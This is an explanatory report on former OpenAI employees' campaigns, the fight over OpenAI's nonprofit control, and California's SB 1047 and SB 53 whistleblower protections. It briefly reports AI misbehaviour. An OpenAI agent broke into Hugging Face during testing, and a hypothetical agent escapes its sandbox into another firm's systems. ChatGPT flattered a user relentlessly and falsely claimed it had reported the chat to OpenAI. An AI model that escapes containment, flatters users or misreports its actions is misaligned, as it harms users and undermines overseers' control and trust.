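Most of the senators asked about other subjects. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election material and payment for journalists, John Kennedy about labels for AI-generated content, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy. Blumenthal said he hoped to have the text of a bill based on the framework "very, very shortly". That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing such a bill, although members of the subcommittee later sponsored bills on AI testing and whistleblowers.

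A year after the hearing, the Judiciary Committee took evidence about chatbots and children from witnesses including Matthew Raine, who blames ChatGPT for the death of his son Adam. A senator asked him about contract terms that send disputes to private arbitration and treat users' chat logs as the company's property. Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that companies should not be allowed to use fine print to keep such evidence from the public. Secrecy was again the issue, but this time the evidence came from a family who had learned what happened without help from anyone inside OpenAI.

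Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September 2026, after the public had learned more about failures by OpenAI's agents. The letter, published by Blumenthal's office, concerned reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of those failures. Saunders had asked Blumenthal's subcommittee two years earlier to make such testing compulsory, but outside auditors still needed the company's cooperation.

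## Former staff in the dispute over OpenAI's control, and their later campaigns

Congress had given itself no power over OpenAI's safety decisions, but two state attorneys general already had some, because a charity controlled the company and attorneys general are responsible for making charities keep to their stated purpose. They were Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI is based, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end the charity's control. Former employees opposed the plan in court and in a letter to both attorneys general, and OpenAI dropped the most disputed part in May 2025.

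### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, according to ProMarket (2025), and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit.

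Under the December plan, the subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The corporation would have run the business, while the nonprofit would have kept a minority of the shares and funded work in fields such as health care, education and science.

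OpenAI's reasons were mostly financial. In a 2025 letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because its existing structure did not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change to that structure. It argued that if it could not compete for funds, companies with no charitable mission might build AGI first.

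Suppose a new model is ready to sell, but its safety tests need another two months and a competitor is about to launch. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could delay the release until the tests were finished, even if the delay ruined the investors. Directors of an independent public benefit corporation could also delay it, but they would have to consider the shareholders' losses, and only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong. The attorneys general would have lost their power to enforce the mission against the people running the business.

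Many of the former staff had joined OpenAI on the understanding that the mission came first. Jan Leike wrote that the plan was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI", and Miles Brundage warned that the nonprofit was losing control, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

### The former employees' brief

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, was already suing the company for abandoning its charitable mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people outside a case offer the court information. Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the Right to Warn group, filed it for them.

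Four of the twelve had signed the Right to Warn letter by name: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright. The others were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy, according to Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*.

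The former staff wrote that OpenAI had cited its nonprofit control to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom turned down Google or Anthropic as a result. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reports their account that Altman stressed the importance of the nonprofit's oversight at a staff meeting in late 2020.

The former employees also relied on OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. They argued that a company controlled by shareholders could not credibly make this promise, because the shareholders would want it to race to catch up.

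The twelve were well placed to describe what recruiters and managers had told them. It is harder to know whether the charter ever restrained OpenAI, since the company has never had to act on its promise to help a competitor. In a declaration attached to the brief, Markov called the charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while "providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". His view is hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief, because if the charter had never constrained anyone, the company would lose less by abandoning the structure behind it. The best answer is probably that an attorney general can still use a legal duty that managers ignore.

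Markov also accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the exit agreements. The documents Altman signed are not enough to prove that he lied. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, though he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. He said his position had nothing to do with Musk.

OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The first point did not address the objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control of the business even if it survived. The comparison with Anthropic was fairer, but Anthropic had not raised money as a charity or promised that a charity would govern it.

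On 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, refused the former employees permission to file their brief. The judge explained in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. Extra evidence makes little difference at this stage of a lawsuit, because when a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Gonzalez Rogers did not reject the former employees' account, and in the same order she let several of Musk's claims proceed, including fraud and breach of charitable trust.

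Two weeks later, OpenAI quoted the rejected brief in a letter to Bonta. The former employees had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" in an effort to stop OpenAI from dismantling it. OpenAI cited the phrase as evidence that creating a for-profit subsidiary had been consistent with the mission.

### Not for Private Gain

Later in April, ten former OpenAI employees joined lawyers, economists and campaigners in writing to the attorneys general. Their letter, *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Page Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. Five of the ten had also signed the court brief: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry. The Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed the letter.

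The legal argument began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which commit it to making AGI benefit humanity and not to anyone's private gain. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The directors of a Delaware charity may not approve a transaction that clearly threatens its purpose, and the signatories argued that giving up control of a leading AI company would do so.

They also argued that no price could make up for the loss, because a richer nonprofit could pay for schools and clinics but could not buy back the same influence over how AGI is built. They said it would be like a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes.

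OpenAI's strongest reply was that a nonprofit gains little from controlling a company that has fallen behind. Hedley and colleagues accepted that competitiveness might matter, but pointed out that OpenAI was assuming humanity would be better off if it built AGI before its competitors did. The main reason to believe this was the nonprofit's duty to the public, which the plan would remove. They also said OpenAI had never explained why it needed to end nonprofit control to offer investors simpler shares.

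The letter's list of OpenAI's failures was less careful. It said the company had "reneged" on its pledge of 20 percent of its computing power, although the pledge still had more than two years to run.

Hedley told the Associated Press that he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". He and the others complained that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from the promise. They did not rule out a commercial company developing AGI responsibly.

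### What became of nonprofit control

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, with ordinary shares instead of capped profits. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

The announcement showed that OpenAI had found a way to simplify its shares without giving up nonprofit control, which supported the former employees' case. Altman said that SoftBank, which could have halved its $40 billion investment if the restructuring failed, remained committed. But Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ProMarket that a nonprofit with a minority of the shares would need extra voting rights, and asked who would choose its directors and keep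 them informed.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Jennings had issued a statement that she did not object and Bonta had signed an agreement with the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. The main conditions were:

- The foundation alone appoints the business's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
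- A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Yes | No | Yes |
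| The mission comes before profit | Yes | No, directors weigh both | On safety and security questions |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | No, though the nonprofit controls the company that would own it |

In the earlier example, where two months of safety tests remain, the directors would now have to ignore the cost to shareholders. But someone first has to decide whether a question is about safety. Whether to delay a dangerous model is clearly a safety question. Advertising in a chatbot might be one if it manipulates users, or an ordinary business decision if it does not.

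The conditions also depend heavily on the foundation's independence. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves. The power to halt a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).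 The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, the question the former employees had tried to address.

### Who changed OpenAI's course

OpenAI said it had kept the nonprofit in control "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general, Bonta and Jennings. It did not mention Musk or its former employees. OpenAI had reasons not to credit people who were suing or criticizing it, but its explanation is plausible because the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the plan.

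The attorneys general were involved well before the former employees wrote to them. Jennings had told the federal court in Musk's case that she was reviewing the restructuring, and a coalition of California nonprofits had asked Bonta to investigate in January 2025. The coalition, which grew to about 50 organizations, filed a petition on 9 April, two days before the twelve former employees went to court.

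Musk's lawsuit threatened to delay the plan beyond SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025. In February 2025 he also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to argue that they were worth much less. But OpenAI could describe his objections as those of a competitor, and did so at length in its letter to Bonta.

The former staff had no legal power and failed to get their brief before the judge, but they could describe what OpenAI had promised its employees, and most of them had no competing AI company to promote. They also helped move the argument away from price. Musk's offer and much of the California campaign concerned what the nonprofit's assets were worth, while Hedley and colleagues insisted that the nonprofit should not sell control at all.

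OpenAI conceded on control but kept its plan to remove the profit cap. That fits the former staff's priorities, but it also fits the simpler explanation that control was easiest for the attorneys general to defend in court and the cap was what investors most wanted to remove. The former employees probably strengthened the attorneys general's case, but there is no good evidence that they changed the outcome.

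### Forecasts, articles and audits

Besides taking part in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, former staff tried several ways of influencing people without revealing confidential information. Some of them had also written a letter about California's AI bill.

Kokotajlo, who had been willing to lose his equity to speak freely, turned to forecasting. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company automates its own AI research. It has two endings: one in which the company races on and its AI kills almost everyone, and another in which the company slows down and regains control of its systems, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The following month, Vice President JD Vance said on a New York Times podcast that he had read *AI 2027*.

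Few former employees have had a reader that senior, but the scenario did not obviously change policy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*. How convincing the scenario is also depends on its assumptions, and in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for AGI to a later date, around 2030.

Steven Adler wrote about harms that outsiders could check. In October 2025 he published an analysis of conversations between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe over three weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler tested 200 of ChatGPT's messages with classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop. The classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. ChatGPT had also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI, which it could not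 do.

Adler examined a single case, chosen because it had gone badly wrong, so it does not indicate how common such conversations are. But because Brooks supplied the transcript and OpenAI's tools were public, Adler could give precise evidence of a product's failure without breaching confidentiality. He could not have done this for a model still in testing, whose conversations only the company can see.

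Miles Brundage tried to get outsiders that kind of access. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) with $7.5 million in funding. It promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies but does not conduct them. AVERI and researchers from other organizations proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access and must trust much of what the company tells them. The highest level would give them evidence strong enough for countries to rely on in an international agreement.

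Brundage's work could make one of Saunders's requests to the Senate practical, because a law requiring outside testing is of little use unless someone has worked out what the testers need to see. But a standard does not itself require companies to give testers that access.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and directed the writing of the safety reports for the company's main product launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

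Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, and the Hugging Face break-in was one of his examples.

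Robinson wanted AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) quoted his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release. Redundancy means that if one safeguard fails, another can still prevent an accident.

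Altman's argument that early release exposes flaws often holds for ordinary faults, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery. Robinson's argument is stronger for irreversible failures. But the nuclear comparison is imperfect, because engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than how an AI agent might. Extra safeguards also help less if they share a weakness, such as all relying on similar AI models to detect misbehaviour.

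Robinson's resignation prompted another public reply from OpenAI, which said that it continued to improve its safety measures. He left soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report did not connect the two events.

### Pacing the Frontier

A company that adopted Robinson's slower planning on its own might lose its lead to competitors. Employees of AI companies had raised this problem two months earlier, on 28 July 2026, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

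The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories to the letter at launch, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Willison, the total later reached 1,324, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, who had not signed the Right to Warn letter, signed this one as head of his own AI company.

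Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and were not asking for one immediately. The day after its publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Former staff had been warning about a race between laboratories since 2024, which may have made the idea more familiar to their old colleagues. But Axios attributed the sudden support to that summer's rapid advances in AI. The government had also begun to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own.

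It was also much safer to sign *Pacing the Frontier* than the Right to Warn letter. The earlier letter criticized its signatories' employers, and those who still worked at OpenAI had signed it anonymously. The 2026 signatories accused no company of wrongdoing and revealed nothing confidential, and some of their own bosses had signed too. Their number is good evidence that people in the industry were worried about how fast it was moving, but it doesn't show much about whether an employee could safely criticize her own company's decisions.

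## California's route from a vetoed bill to a law

State law partly determines whether employees can safely criticize their company's decisions. California lawmakers tried twice to protect AI workers who report dangers that break no law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced both. SB 53 protects fewer people than SB 1047 or its own early drafts would have.

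### SB 1047's whistleblower section

SB 1047 was mainly about the safety of very large AI models, those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, pay for a yearly outside audit and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The June 2024 version defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, or similarly serious harm.

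The bill included protections for some whistleblowers before the Right to Warn letter appeared. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a clause that would have let employees tell the state attorney general if their company was breaking the bill's rules. The clause did not cover dangers that broke no rule, the gap the letter's signatories complained about two months later.

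Lawmakers then closed much of that gap. The final version of *SB 1047* would also have protected employees who told the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The protections covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Developers would also have needed an anonymous internal reporting channel, open to their contractors' staff.

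Daniel Kokotajlo supported the bill partly because of these terms. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024), he believed that SB 1047 would have prevented Microsoft's unapproved tests of an OpenAI model in India in 2022, or led an employee to report them promptly. This is doubtful. The Assembly's privacy committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill, so its main duties would almost certainly not have applied to GPT-4 in 2022. A chatbot test on a few thousand users was also unlikely to cause mass casualties. The bill would have been more useful to someone who saw a company skip its own safety procedures on a later, larger model.

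### OpenAI's opposition and the former employees' reply

OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose the bill. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI supported the bill's intent but thought that national security risks such as biological weapons were "best managed by the federal government and agencies". The company argued that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. It also quoted a warning by Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

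The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower section, even in long letters to lawmakers, and had objected mainly to the testing requirements and the cost to smaller firms. When reporters asked OpenAI about the section, the company pointed to its own policy, which let employees raise issues with any government agency.

On 22 August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, replied to their former employer in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly", and were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill. They had four answers to its objections:

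- The federal proposals that OpenAI preferred did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.
- Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and if it ever did, it could override California's law.
- OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would make it show the public that it was keeping them.
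- OpenAI had also threatened to leave the European Union over its AI law, and had stayed. The bill would in any case apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

The point about voluntary commitments is the strongest, because OpenAI could hardly call requirements unworkable after promising to meet them. The last answer deals with only half of Lofgren's warning, because a company that could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters could still decide not to sell a model in California. OpenAI's concern about expertise also had some merit, since a state office that receives a report about a biological threat needs someone who can evaluate it.

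Saunders and Kokotajlo overstated one of their examples of OpenAI's failures. They wrote that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India" in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures, without mentioning that Microsoft had run the tests.

In their August letter, the two men accepted narrower protections than they had sought in June, when they asked companies to let staff go to the public as a last resort. They praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they called part of a careful balance with companies' intellectual property. On this bill, at least, their position was close to the one Charlie Bullock later defended.

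Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

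Newsom did not mention the whistleblower section in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. But he wanted more evidence about where AI was heading, so he commissioned a group of AI experts to report on how California should regulate frontier models.

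### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It is mostly a transparency law. AGORA's online copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has no equivalent of SB 1047's annual audits or its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom probably objected less to the size test, which he had criticized, than to the duties SB 1047 attached to it.

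The law calls a company that trains such a model a frontier developer, and a large one if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. All frontier developers must report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one.

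The law's main whistleblower protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and a theft of model weights that causes harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

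A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as "a foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss of over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

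- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Risks from the federal government's lawful activities or from information that is already public do not count. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

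In June 2024, the San Francisco engineer had no protection for warning that a model would help a novice make a pathogen. She would probably have it now, if she had good grounds to expect harm on that scale. But LawAI points out that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. An evaluator who found that a model could help an amateur bring down a power grid could not rely on the catastrophic-risk provision, even if she expected hundreds of deaths.

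Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI and Tech Policy Press doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. An employee who wanted to tell a Senate subcommittee about a catastrophic risk, as Saunders did after leaving OpenAI, could not be sure of protection.

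Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously and in good faith. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. This gives staff part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted, since reports must reach the board, but the channel does not send them to a regulator or independent organization. Employees can report to the attorney general without first using the channel or waiting for the company's investigation.

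An employee may report internally if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. She could therefore use the channel properly and still be unable to sue if the company retaliates. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

A frontier developer may not make or enforce any contract term that stops a covered employee from making these protected reports. The law does not prohibit non-disparagement clauses in general, and it does not mention vested equity or former employees. OpenAI could not use a clause like the one in its old exit agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not prevent it from using the clause against public criticism.

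An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the burden of proof is the same as under California's older whistleblower law. She can ask a court for a temporary order, for example to block a dismissal, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can award her attorney's fees.

The compensation she would receive is less certain. Tech Policy Press criticises the statute for not specifying back pay or damages and for still allowing companies to force disputes into private arbitration. LawAI thinks she would be entitled to damages under California's existing labour law, but calls the $10,000 civil penalty for retaliation meagre. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules.

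### How the protection narrowed

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 27 March version, describes protection for every employee of a developer that had spent at least $100 million on training a model. The committee had received no timely opposition. By July, the bill had gained transparency rules and covered contractors as well as employees of large developers, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

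According to San Francisco Public Press, the restriction to safety roles was added between 2 and 5 September, shortly before the final votes. In a September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Several trade groups still opposed the bill or wanted further changes, while Anthropic supported it.

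| Version | Who could report a danger that broke no law | How serious the danger had to be |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Nobody | Not applicable |
| SB 1047, as passed | All employees and officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risk | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm |
| SB 53, March 2025 | All employees | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
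| SB 53, as signed | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |

The required number of casualties fell by half, but the law narrowed in other ways. The March version covered any cyberattack that could do enough damage, while the final version covers only those carried out without meaningful human oversight.

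It is not known who asked for the September changes. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from companies and campaigners but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's office confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

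David Evan Harris, who testified to the US Senate alongside Saunders in September 2024, had described this kind of bargaining, saying that California lobbyists could take well-intentioned language at the last minute and "turn it into something that is meaningless".

### Is the protection an illusion?

Critics of the final law say it appears to protect AI workers but leaves most of them out. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but found the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, told San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause enough damage.

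Their complaint about who is covered is well founded. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and companies use them to test models for dangerous abilities, but the law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. Even employees may not know whether it protects them. LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

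The critics are less convincing about timing. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, staff could report a safety problem only after it had killed or injured someone, but the statute's list of critical safety incidents defines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Wiener was therefore right that the protection applied before harm as well as after. Rosenberg's objection still has force, because someone who expects 40 deaths does not qualify for protection, and casualties are hard to estimate for a technology with so little history.

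Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the restriction as a compromise. He said that protecting too many people would sharply increase the number who used the protection unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. He gave no evidence for the predicted increase. The law already limits the risk to trade secrets, because employees can report only to officials or inside the company, and their reports are exempt from California's public records law. Extending protection to engineers on product teams would not have allowed them to disclose trade secrets to the press.

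Wiener defended SB 53 by saying it protected people who reported a dangerous practice even if the practice broke no law, which he called "a very bold new step". This was new for AI workers in California, but San Francisco Public Press pointed out that American aviation, car and railway workers had long had similar protection, and that their protection also covered contractors.

The critics mostly overlooked the best argument that the protection is not illusory. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government, and SB 53 made it illegal to violate several safety practices that had been voluntary. LawAI concludes that any employee, not just those SB 53 covers, can report that a company has misled the public about catastrophic risk, ignored its own published framework or failed to report a serious incident. Jacob Hilton complained in 2024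 that outsiders could not tell whether AI companies were keeping their safety commitments. Employees can now tell the attorney general when a company breaks a commitment, at least if it appears in the framework. But each company writes its own framework, and a vaguer one will be harder to violate.

### An evaluator who goes to the attorney general

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI's office in San Francisco is testing a new AI agent, and the agent escapes its isolated test environment and gets into another company's computers. Her managers shut it down but restart the tests the next day with the same safeguards. She thinks restarting them is reckless and tells the attorney general.

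She is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess this kind of risk, and she has gone to a permitted recipient. It is less certain that the danger is serious enough. The agent evaded its developer's control, which is one of the three kinds of behaviour in the definition, but she also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She would have a good case if the agent had reached a hospital network and shown that it could disable equipment, but she might not if it had only copied files from a small software firm.

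She may instead be able to report a breach of the transparency rules, which would not require her to estimate casualties. OpenAI probably did not have to report the escape, since a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. But if OpenAI had promised in its published framework to stop testing after an escape until it had fixed the cause, restarting the next day would break the framework and therefore the law.

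A whistleblower at OpenAI may need to hand over confidential test records to prove her claim. California's older whistleblower law does not protect people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, but SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exception. If OpenAI fired her, she could ask a court to suspend the dismissal while she sued.

Her report might still achieve nothing. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company has not broken a law. He could pass her report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. If the company had violated its framework, he could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million.

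### An engineer who tells a nonprofit

Suppose an engineer who maintains OpenAI's payment systems sees the logs of the same escape. He doubts that state officials would understand them, so he sends a summary to a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

He is probably not a covered employee, though he could try to argue otherwise if his work included security. His status would make no difference here because a nonprofit is not on the law's list of recipients. The evaluator would also lose her protection if she sent the nonprofit the same summary. OpenAI could enforce its confidentiality agreement against either of them, no matter how serious the danger or how careful the nonprofit. Bullock described this gap after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

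The engineer would have been safer going to the attorney general, but only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, for example by ignoring its framework. He could not rely on SB 53 to report a danger if the company had broken no rule, even if the danger threatened thousands of people. The older law's exception for trade secrets would also apply to whatever he handed over.

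Tech Policy Press suggests that employees not covered by SB 53 may still have a claim under California's public policy exception. An employee would have to persuade a court that public policy favoured sending company information to a private group, and would not learn the court's answer until long after losing their job.

### Use since January 2026

SB 53's protections took effect at the start of 2026, but outsiders cannot simply ask the state how many people have used them, because the exemption from the public records law covers staff reports. The first official account is due in 2027, because from 1 January that year the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the disclosures his office has reviewed.

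A low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean that staff had few serious concerns, that they did not trust the law, or that the company's internal channel was working. The attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI that autumn is also a weak test, because the Hugging Face break-in was already public and his office did not need a whistleblower to learn of it.

### New York's RAISE Act

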